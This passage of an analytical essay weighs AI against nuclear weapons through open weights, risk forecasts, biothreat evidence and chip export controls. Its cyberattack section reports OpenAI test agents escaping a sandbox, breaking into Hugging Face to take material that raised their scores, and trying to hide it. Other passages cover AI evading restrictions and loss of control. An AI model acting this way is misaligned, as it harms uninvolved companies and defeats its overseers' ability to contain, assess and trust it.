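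The file might preserve some of that tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi called such knowledge a major barrier to putting human skills into machines. That was reasonable in 1995, when programmers often tried to write skills down as rules. A model learns from examples, so it can acquire a skill that nobody has put into words. If models become good at AI research, anyone who keeps a copy of one will also keep part of the tacit knowledge needed to build the next.

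Copies of an AI model are also very hard to take back. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them but could do nothing about the copies on people's own computers. Many developers now publish their weights deliberately, giving up control of them from the start.

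Mollman reported that after Gates showed Buffett ChatGPT, Buffett joked to a local television station that he would like to ask it how it was going to get rid of the human race, and "pull the plug out before it does it". OpenAI could shut down ChatGPT because it controls the machines that run it, but nobody could shut down an open-weight model with thousands of copies in dozens of countries.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The Soviet Union, working from a stolen design, got the atomic bomb four years after the United States. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January, an open one might have it by May, and anyone with suitable hardware could then use it. A government would have only those months to prepare hospitals or power companies for the danger.

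The four-month gap could change, however. Such estimates rest on tests, which may miss weaknesses that matter in real work. More importantly, the gap depends on a fairly small number of companies that can afford to train strong models and choose to give them away. If those companies stopped publishing models or couldn't get enough chips, the gap would widen. The models already published would remain available, but they would not improve unless somebody trained them further.

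So Buffett's claim fits AI best once a company has released a model. Until then, the company can keep the model private, restrict it or delete it, provided that nobody steals it, but afterwards it can do very little to control it. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Mediocre translation software, for example, would hurt nobody even if it were permanently available.

### Could people stop building more powerful AI?

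In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace argued that people hold back from valuable technologies more often than they notice. Her examples include human cloning, genetic modification of people, geoengineering and nuclear power. Scientists know how to do at least some of each, and in several cases countries held back without a treaty requiring it. She concluded that trying to slow AI down would be fairly ordinary.

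The usual reply is that AI makes money. South Africa could dismantle its six bombs without disrupting businesses or their customers, whereas millions of people already use AI at work, and investors have spent enormous sums expecting that millions more will. Most of Grace's examples, such as human cloning, are of things that few people depended on when the restraint began.

Nuclear power is a better test, because people did depend on it. Around the turn of the century, Germany decided to phase out its reactors, and it closed the last three in 2023. A country can therefore abandon a technology that it uses every day. But the phase-out took Germany more than twenty years, Germany had other ways to make electricity, and other countries went on building reactors.

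The commercial argument against giving up AI altogether is much stronger than the one against declining to build more powerful AI. If companies stopped training larger models, their customers could keep using the ones they have. The companies would lose future income, and their investors would object, but no hospital or law firm would have to go back to working without AI. Some developers paused part of their training in 2026, so a short halt is possible. A halt of several years would be much harder, because each company would have to trust its rivals to keep to it.

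Buffett doubts that they would, which is why he said that somebody was going to do it. But such a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. MacKenzie gives the example of Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies believed it and planned their investments around it, which helped make it true. Similarly, a company that is certain its rivals will build a dangerous system has a reason to build it first. Kennedy, by contrast, made his forecast while trying to win a ban on nuclear tests, and he said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful".

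## Is AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons?

Musk has claimed since 2014 that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Gates made a similar claim in stronger terms in September 2026. Neither has explained how he measures danger. A technology might count as more dangerous because it is more likely to kill people or because it could kill more people in the worst case, and AI could rank above nuclear weapons on one of these measures and below them on the other.

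### Who has ranked AI against the bomb

In August 2014 Musk recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers. He added that people had to be "super careful" with AI because it was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. The superintelligence that Bostrom's book discusses still does not exist.

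By March 2018 Musk had dropped the "potentially", telling an audience at the SXSW festival in Texas that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes", according to Eurasia Review's *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*. He was still talking about superintelligence. Narrow AI, which does one kind of task, would eliminate jobs and improve weapons, he said, but it was not a "species-level risk". His evidence was the speed of progress. *Our Last Innovation* (Preliasco, 2018) reports that he cited AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Its successor learned the game by playing against itself and passed human level in about 70 hours. This showed that a program could improve very quickly at a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, but not that it could harm people.

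Musk said AI was a greater danger than nuclear warheads and asked why no public body oversaw it. *Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads* (Lepitak, 2018) quotes him as calling the lack of oversight "insane".

In September 2026, after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, Musk reposted his own 2014 message and pointed out that it was 12 years old, as 1news.az's *Илон Маск* reported. He has also put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*. To rank AI against nuclear weapons, he would also need an estimate for nuclear war.

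In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known statement that mentions both dangers. It is a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Altman, Amodei, Gates and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, signed it. The statement doesn't rank the two dangers, which probably helped it attract so many signatures, because people who disagreed about which was greater could still agree that both deserved attention.

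In July 2023 Bill Gates wrote that the risks of AI were "real but manageable", according to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Calls AI Self-Regulation 'Insane'*. But in September 2026 he told New York Times podcast host Ezra Klein that AI was "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near". He added that AI makes nuclear weapons look like nothing, according to *Bill Gates med ny advarsel* (Panduro, 2026), a Danish newspaper report on the interview.

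Two days earlier, NBC had asked Gates whether AI could wipe out humanity. He answered that it was powerful enough to "drive events that cause a billion deaths", but "pretty hard to get to 100 percent", according to Townhall's *Bill Gates Says AI Could Cause Billions of Deaths* (2026). Given the question, Gates almost certainly meant 100 per cent of people, so he was saying that AI would probably not kill everyone. Panduro took the figure to be a degree of certainty.

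Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, thinks AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Fox News that "we know how to control nuclear weapons" but "we don't yet know how to control AI" (NDTV, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what their makers intend, publicly supported him. He estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade, though he thought the risk from current models was low.

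### They have different disasters in mind

Gates told NPR in *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026) that his worries about AI include biological and cyber attacks, lost jobs, emotional dependence and loss of control. He considers misuse by people with bad intentions the more pressing danger and loss of control a longer-term one, according to International Business Times.

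Gates doesn't expect the worst from cyberattacks either. He told CBS News that big ones are bad but "aren't civilization-ending" (quoted in Poulos, 2026, *Bill Gates is right about cyberattacks. That's the scary part*). If so, most of his billion deaths would have to come from disease. Before he was worried about AI, he told the 2017 Munich Security Conference that bioterrorism could kill more people than nuclear weapons (Shen, 2017). His comparison is therefore mostly between nuclear weapons and a man-made plague, which he thinks AI makes easier to produce.

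Musk and Coxon are mainly afraid that people will lose control of the AI itself. Nuclear weapons can be stolen, launched by mistake or used by a reckless leader, and each of these has a rough counterpart in AI. But a bomb can't form a plan of its own or stop its owners from dismantling it. If AI systems become able to do these things, they will pose a kind of danger that has little precedent in the history of nuclear weapons.

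### What nuclear weapons have done and could do

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. The lower figure comes from American estimates made soon after the war, and the higher one from a later study led by Japanese scientists. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how many people were in the two cities, and the fires destroyed many of the records.

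Estimated deaths from a modern nuclear war are far higher, mostly because of hunger. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues examined what would happen to the world's food if burning cities sent soot into the upper atmosphere. The soot would block sunlight for years, and the colder weather would cause harvests to fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. The researchers put different amounts of soot into a climate model, fed the resulting weather into models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people the remaining food could keep alive.

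In the smallest war scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions and fires kill 27 million people, and about 255 million more have no food by the end of the second year. In the largest scenario, the United States, Russia and their allies use 4,400 weapons, fewer than half of the warheads that armed forces now hold for possible use. About 360 million people die directly, and more than 5 billion starve.

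These totals depend on severe assumptions. International food trade stops completely. Each country diverts half its animal feed to people and gives as many of them as it can just enough food to survive, while everyone else gets nothing. In practice, some countries might keep exporting food, and farmers might switch to hardier crops. But the researchers left out much of the violence and disease that would probably follow.

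The amount of soot is more controversial. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled the fires from a 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan. They found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to wash it out within weeks, so the effect on the climate would be small. Scientists who expect a nuclear winter replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn. If Reisner is right about larger wars too, famine would kill far fewer people. But nearly all of the 360 million direct deaths would still occur, because they don't depend on the climate.

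Gates's figure of a billion deaths is about a fifth of Xia's estimate for a war between the United States and Russia, so it does not support the claim that AI makes nuclear weapons look like nothing. He could still defend ranking AI as the greater danger by arguing that a man-made plague is more likely than a nuclear war, since a few people might cause a plague without any government's approval.

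No plague has killed a billion people. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million, or about 3 per cent of humanity. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe, but that was before anyone had vaccines or knew what germs were. Specialists take the possibility of a designed pathogen seriously because it might be worse than anything in nature, but such a disaster has no precedent comparable to Hiroshima.

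### Can a small group make a plague with AI?

Constantin (2026) reports in *'The most dangerous thing'* that Gates told Klein "we crossed the bio threshold early this year". Gates said that small groups with the latest AI tools can now design a new pathogen, which only nation states could do before.

Some published research partly supports Gates's claim that a small group could design new viruses with AI. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, reported that an AI model had generated complete genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. However, the scientists were experts with a good laboratory, the viruses were harmless to people, and the model's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data.

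Gates also exaggerates how much protection there was before AI. In 2017 a Canadian university team revealed that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. The work cost about $100,000 and used no AI. Small skilled groups could already make some dangerous viruses, so AI matters most if it helps unskilled people make them, or skilled people make much worse ones.

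Hong and colleagues tested the first possibility in a trial published in February 2026. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other group (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

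The trial is only partly reassuring about the models of 2025. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI reduced the chance) to 2.62. Too few people finished for the trial to detect a modest benefit. More importantly, the models available when Gates spoke were about a year newer, and nobody has published a similar trial of them.

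AI companies have reached more cautious conclusions than Gates. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to a new model because it could not rule out, though it had not shown, that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In June 2026 the company judged that its Mythos 5 model, with the safeguards removed, could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources, but that it had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which concerns entirely new chemical or biological weapons. Gates spoke of a single threshold, and it isn't clear which he meant. The companies largely agree with him if he meant that AI can give some help to a bioterrorist, but his claim goes well beyond the published evidence if he meant that a small group can now design and make a new plague.

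Designing a pathogen is only one step in a biological attack. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with several trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and apparently hurt nobody with either. It then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Much of the sect's trouble with biological weapons came from a lack of practical know-how, which also delayed Soviet and Iraqi bomb-makers. AI might supply some of that know-how, and the Hong trial was an early attempt to find out how much.

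According to Tech Brew, Gates thinks the risk of bioterrorism is about 50 times that of a natural pandemic. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a natural pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 has about a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year. Fifty times that is 100 per cent, so Gates can't mean the yearly chance of a disaster that size. He may have meant expected deaths, or been comparing bioterrorism with a much rarer kind of pandemic, but nobody can check the figure without knowing which.

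### Cyberattacks and agents that broke the rules

There is better evidence that AI can break into computers. Gates pointed out to Klein that recent models have found security flaws in code that people had been checking for more than 20 years, as Constantin reported. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, have also attacked real companies.

The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had put them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world. The agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold material related to the test. They then broke into its systems and took information that raised their scores, according to Hindustan Times'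 *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed attacks by their own models, but those models already had internet access, in some cases by accident.

None of these attacks appears to have injured anyone, and in every case the developers had deliberately removed safeguards to test what the models could do. But at OpenAI, hundreds of agents worked together to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test, which nobody had asked them to do. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals next time.

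A cyberattack could kill people. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of a company that ran blood tests for several London hospitals, and one of the hospitals later concluded that a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death. An AI system that attacked hundreds of hospitals at once could do far more damage. But a cyberattack alone seems unlikely to kill as many people as a nuclear war unless it shut off power or water for months or set off nuclear weapons.

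### A bomb cannot work around a lock

Coxon is only partly right that people know how to control nuclear weapons. In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. One of the bombs completed most of the steps needed to explode as it fell, and an engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. Buffett's stories of close calls show that no one reliably controls the governments that own the weapons, either.

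But Coxon has identified a real difference. After accidents of this kind, engineers fitted better switches and locks, and these worked because a bomb doesn't react to them. An AI agent may look for a way around an obstacle, as the agents in OpenAI's sandbox did. The better the system is at solving problems, the harder it is to design a restriction it won't defeat.

Breaching a company is still far short of killing everyone. To do that, an AI system would need to be capable enough to overpower human institutions, pursue an aim that conflicted with people's survival, and keep going when people tried to stop it. Coxon expects "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power, as quoted in The New Indian Express article *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. He thinks companies could build them through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system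 builds a better successor with little or no human help. Models already help build new ones, but no system yet improves itself this way.

Experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Peter Slattery of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told ABC News that he found the worst scenario somewhat credible, but that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about whether the process leading to it would work. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought extinction received more attention than its likelihood justified. Nvidia's Jensen Huang goes further and accuses AI leaders of inventing such fears.

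Researchers have no equivalent of Xia's study for this kind of disaster. Her estimate may be wrong, but other scientists can check each step separately: how much a city burns, how high the soot rises, how much a field yields when it is two degrees colder. Nobody knows how to calculate what a superintelligence would want or whether people could stop it. Anyone comparing the two risks therefore has to rely largely on judgement, and several researchers have tried to collect such judgements systematically.

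### What happens when the same people judge both

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 researchers in natural language processing whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who answered, 36 per cent agreed.

This result was striking for a profession that builds the technology, particularly since the survey predated ChatGPT's release. But "plausible" is a weak word, and a researcher could agree while thinking nuclear war much more likely. The question also covered only decisions made by AI, not a terrorist's use of a chatbot for advice, so it left out most of what worries Gates. Some participants, however, objected that all-out nuclear war was too high a bar and said they would have agreed to a milder wording.

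The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more useful because its participants gave probabilities. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran it between June and October 2022 and published the results in 2023. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and related subjects. Participants argued in teams, read one another's reasons and revised their estimates.

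The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to fewer than 5,000. The table gives the median estimate of the probability of each by 2100.

| | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
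| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters in the tournament ranked the two technologies differently depending on how many deaths the question required. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Their estimates are consistent because they imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, but only about one nuclear catastrophe in 54. These are ratios of medians, so they are only a rough guide to what any one person believed. A hostile superintelligence might keep looking for survivors, whereas a nuclear war would end when the weapons ran out or the governments collapsed. Even in the largest war Xia modeled, some countries, such as Australia, could still feed their people.

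The experts' figures were higher for AI on both questions, but the AI figures came from specialists in AI and the nuclear figures from specialists in nuclear weapons. People often choose a subject because it worries them, and those who studied AI risk in 2022 were a small and unusual group. About four in ten of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common topic, compared with about one in ten of the superforecasters.

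The tournament was also meant to test persuasion, but participants persuaded each other very little. After months of discussion, the superforecasters' and AI experts' views on AI still differed widely.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked some of the short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters' median date for this was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low figures for AI, but not a decisive one, because someone who underestimates how fast AI improves can still be right that the risk is low. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views of the long-term risks.

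In a study published in 2024, it also asked a new set of experts and superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave about 5 per cent and the median superforecaster about 1 per cent. If the risk is the same every year, 1 per cent over roughly 20 years is about 4 per cent by 2100. That matches the tournament's figure for a nuclear catastrophe, but the tournament's definition required about 80 times as many deaths. The later superforecasters therefore seem to have been less worried about nuclear war than the earlier ones. If superforecasters estimated both risks again today, they might well rank AI above nuclear weapons for catastrophes too.

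### How the ranking turns on the threshold

One way to avoid choosing between catastrophe and extinction is to estimate the expected number of deaths, which counts each possible disaster by its size and its likelihood. Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe, which includes the chance of extinction, *e*. Let *x* be the share of humanity that a catastrophe kills when it stops short of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

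8 billion × [(*c* − *e*) × *x* + *e*].

The tournament provides *c* and *e* but not *x*, which is more than 10 per cent by definition. The results below use the superforecasters' medians.

| Share killed in a catastrophe short of extinction | Expected deaths from AI | Expected deaths from nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 million | 37 million |
| 14% | 50 million | 50 million |
| 30% | 72 million | 100 million |

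At 10 per cent, AI is slightly worse, because its greater chance of killing everyone outweighs the greater chance of a nuclear catastrophe. The two are equal at about 14 per cent, and above that nuclear weapons are worse. With the experts' medians, AI is worse at every percentage. The calculation leaves out disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity, such as a nuclear war that destroyed a few dozen cities. Including them would probably raise the nuclear total. The calculation also counts only people alive now. Someone who cares about the generations that extinction would prevent would give *e* far more weight, and would be more likely to agree with Musk.

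The table uses the same *x* for both technologies, but the two values need not match. Gates's billion deaths would be about 12 per cent of humanity, while Xia's largest war would kill well over half. With those two numbers, the superforecasters' estimates give about 48 million expected deaths from AI and about 230 million from nuclear weapons, nearly five times as many. This exaggerates the difference, because most nuclear wars that killed a tenth of humanity would be smaller than Xia's largest. To establish that AI is the greater danger, its critics would have to show that extinction is more likely than the superforecasters thought, as Coxon and Hubinger believe. If Hubinger's 10 per cent is right, AI is the greater danger on any of these measures, but his estimate is more than 25 times the superforecasters', and it covers only a decade.

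## Are AI chips like enriched uranium?

People who believe that AI could be as deadly as nuclear weapons often suggest controlling the chips first. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. When it partly relaxed those restrictions in the winter of 2025–26, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly disagreed about whether selling a chip was anything like selling a nuclear weapon.

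### Amodei's remark at Davos

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the American government, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it was much more powerful than the H20, which the company had designed to sell in China under the earlier rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, made the change formal on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then its default had been to refuse licences for such chips, and now it would judge each application separately. An exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay American customers' orders, and that China would get at most half as many chips of that model as customers in the United States.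 An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

Five days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei called the decision "crazy" and said, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

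The comparison is poor if taken literally, because a chip isn't a weapon and China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, but Amodei's reasoning doesn't depend on it. He said the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making chips, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). He expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with as many brilliant workers as the chips can run. If he is right, a country with more chips will have more of these workers, including hackers and weapons designers. Chips are also the part of AI that China has most trouble supplying for itself, so an American company that sells them to China gives up its country's main advantage.

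### Huang's answer

In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put Amodei's view to Huang. Patel said he was undecided about exports but liked to argue against his guests. He quoted a longer version of the remark, in which Boeing boasts that it made the casings of the missiles sold to North Korea. The line about the casings is meant to mock the idea that America wins as long as the world runs its AI on American hardware.

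Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then suggested that enriched uranium was a closer match for compute, because it has good and bad uses and the United States would not want to send it abroad. Huang called this "a lousy analogy". When Patel raised it again, Huang replied, "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves."

Huang argued that refusing to sell chips to China would not stop it from training a dangerous model. He said China already had abundant energy, huge chip factories and half of the world's AI researchers. Chinese chipmakers can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so they use an older process known as 7-nanometre. But Huang said that chips made this way were roughly as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which companies had trained most current models. If each chip was weaker, China could wire more of them together. In his view, refusing to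 sell would leave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers with the world's second-largest computing market to themselves, and Chinese developers would write their software for Huawei's chips. Since Chinese companies give away many of their models, other countries might then adopt both the models and the hardware they were designed for.

He said the United States should get the newest chips first and have the most of them, so he wasn't proposing to sell China everything. He also said American and Chinese researchers should agree on what not to use AI for. He thought Patel's argument was too broad, because it would apply equally to ordinary processors, memory chips and electricity.

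Tom's Hardware reported that Huang said at Stanford that spring that a billion people had Nvidia GPUs, and that he recommended them to his own children but didn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. This is a fair reply to Amodei's wording but not to Patel's. Most of those billion people have a graphics card for games, while the argument over China is about servers full of much more powerful chips. Similarly, many people have a smoke detector containing a speck of radioactive americium, but that is no reason to stop controlling plutonium.

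Patel noticed a tension in Huang's position. If Nvidia's chips were good enough to win the Chinese market, they must give Chinese companies something that Huawei's did not. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Chinese companies would buy from Huawei, but it also implies that they would be better off with Nvidia. Huang eventually accepted this: "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" They still disagreed about whether the extra compute would matter.

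Both chief executives had money at stake. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Although he owns Nvidia shares, the blogger thezvi concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang cared only about selling chips to China. He also pointed out that Huang and Patel had agreed that GPUs were scarce, which would mean that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American customers.

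Export controls hinder the Chinese AI developers that compete with Amodei's company, Anthropic. Huang complained that the controls sacrificed the chip industry "for the benefit of one company". Anthropic also depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do, because it relies heavily on chips from Google and Amazon. But Nvidia is one of Anthropic's major investors, having agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion. Amodei attacked Nvidia's business soon after that agreement, which suggests that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right.

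### What happened to the H200s

Amodei and Huang both argued as though Washington would decide how many American chips China received. For most of 2026 Beijing decided.

By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which was encouraging them to use Chinese chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones. By August ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By early November several large internet companies had about that many, and some 600,000 more were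 in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that five days later his interim successor, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, and gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) noted that this figure covers every licensed Hopper product, so it doesn't show how many H200s China bought. The known deliveries to the mainland total some tens of thousands.

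These events fit poorly with Amodei's comparison, since a government that saw AI chips as a weapon it desperately needed would be unlikely to leave 600,000 of them in a warehouse. They also partly support Huang's claim that China can make its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, and the foreign share to fall from 34 to 21 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

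Chinese suppliers would gain market share even with poor chips if two governments were keeping foreign ones out, so a large share doesn't show that the market has enough chips, or good ones. Prices are more informative. CNA reported that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which no one may legally export to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would not pay this if Huawei's chips were just as useful to them.

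Some Chinese developers may have trained models on Blackwell chips despite the controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which the researchers took as signs of Blackwell hardware. If they are right, some Chinese companies are getting around the controls, but they also want the banned chips enough to go to some trouble for them.

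### Why a limit on uranium works

Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb. A chain reaction continues only if enough of the neutrons from each splitting nucleus hit another nucleus before they escape. In a small lump, too many escape through the surface. A clever design can reduce the amount needed, but not to almost nothing.

The IAEA therefore uses "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of nuclear material at which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. They are 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 8 kilograms of plutonium, including manufacturing losses. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

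In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, disputed these figures. They argued that a skilled builder could make a small bomb with much less material, and that the IAEA should cut its quantities to about an eighth. Even on their view, fifty years of weapons design had reduced the amount needed by a modest factor, so inspectors can keep looking for much the same thing from one decade to the next.

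Enriched uranium is also slow to make. A centrifuge separates the two forms of uranium only slightly, so a plant needs thousands of them, running for months, to produce enough for one weapon. A government that wants such a plant has to buy unusual metals and precise components, and other governments watch for those orders, but it may still succeed. Iran's plant at Natanz was unknown to the public until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and Pakistan built its bomb with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Controls on uranium have delayed and discouraged many countries but have not stopped every determined one.

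Countries routinely trade enriched uranium as reactor fuel, so Patel was wrong to suggest that they don't send it to each other. The fuel bank that Buffett helped to pay for exists to supply it. Countries restrict the trade more tightly the closer the uranium is to weapons grade. A country can readily buy uranium enriched to 4 per cent if it accepts inspection, but it can buy hardly any enriched to 90 per cent. The United States was once less strict, supplying highly enriched uranium to research reactors abroad from the 1950s, and it later spent decades getting it back.

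Even if chips were like uranium, America might still sell China weaker chips under supervision and withhold the strongest, which is roughly what the January rule did.

Huang's main argument for selling resembles the argument for the fuel bank. He argues that a country that can buy Nvidia's chips has less reason to build up Huawei. But reactor fuel must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, whereas an H200 can train a model without further processing. The offer also came late, because by 2026 Beijing had already decided that it wanted its own chip industry, and it turned most of the H200s away.

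### The case for controlling compute

Girish Sastry and colleagues set out the case for controlling compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip can be in only one place at a time. A government can count chips, measure how powerful they are and withhold them from particular buyers. Large collections are also hard to hide, since a data centre for frontier AI uses as much electricity as a town.

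Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC relies on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. China can't buy these machines, so Patel described its factories as stuck at 7 nanometres. In this respect chips are easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium ore, and more than a dozen have run enrichment plants of some kind, but no country can make the best chips by itself.

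A few days before the interview, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company held back the public release and gave American companies early access so that they could repair the flaws. Patel also argued that if a Chinese company had trained such a model first and run a million copies of it, nobody would have had time to repair the flaws. He cited estimates that China could produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Huang replied that China already had enough computing power to train Mythos.

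### Where chips and uranium part ways

Uranium's enrichment level indicates a lot about what its owner can do with it, but chips have no equivalent grade. The same H200 chip can be used to recommend videos or to search for ways to break into a power company, without any change that a customs officer could measure. Any limit on chips therefore restricts a lot of harmless work, whereas most countries can do without highly enriched uranium because it has so few civilian uses.

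Chips also give off no radiation, but this difference matters little because highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive, and a layer of lead can hide it from a detector. Governments track the uranium mainly by guarding it and keeping careful accounts, and they could do the same with chips. The number of chips is a bigger problem. Twenty-five kilograms of highly enriched uranium is enough for a bomb, and international inspectors account for it by the kilogram. Nvidia sells chips by the million, so a few thousand could go missing without anyone noticing, although training a frontier model quickly would take more than that.

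A more serious difference is that companies can rent chips in a foreign data centre and get the product back as a file. A country can also have its uranium enriched abroad, but the enriched uranium has to be shipped back.

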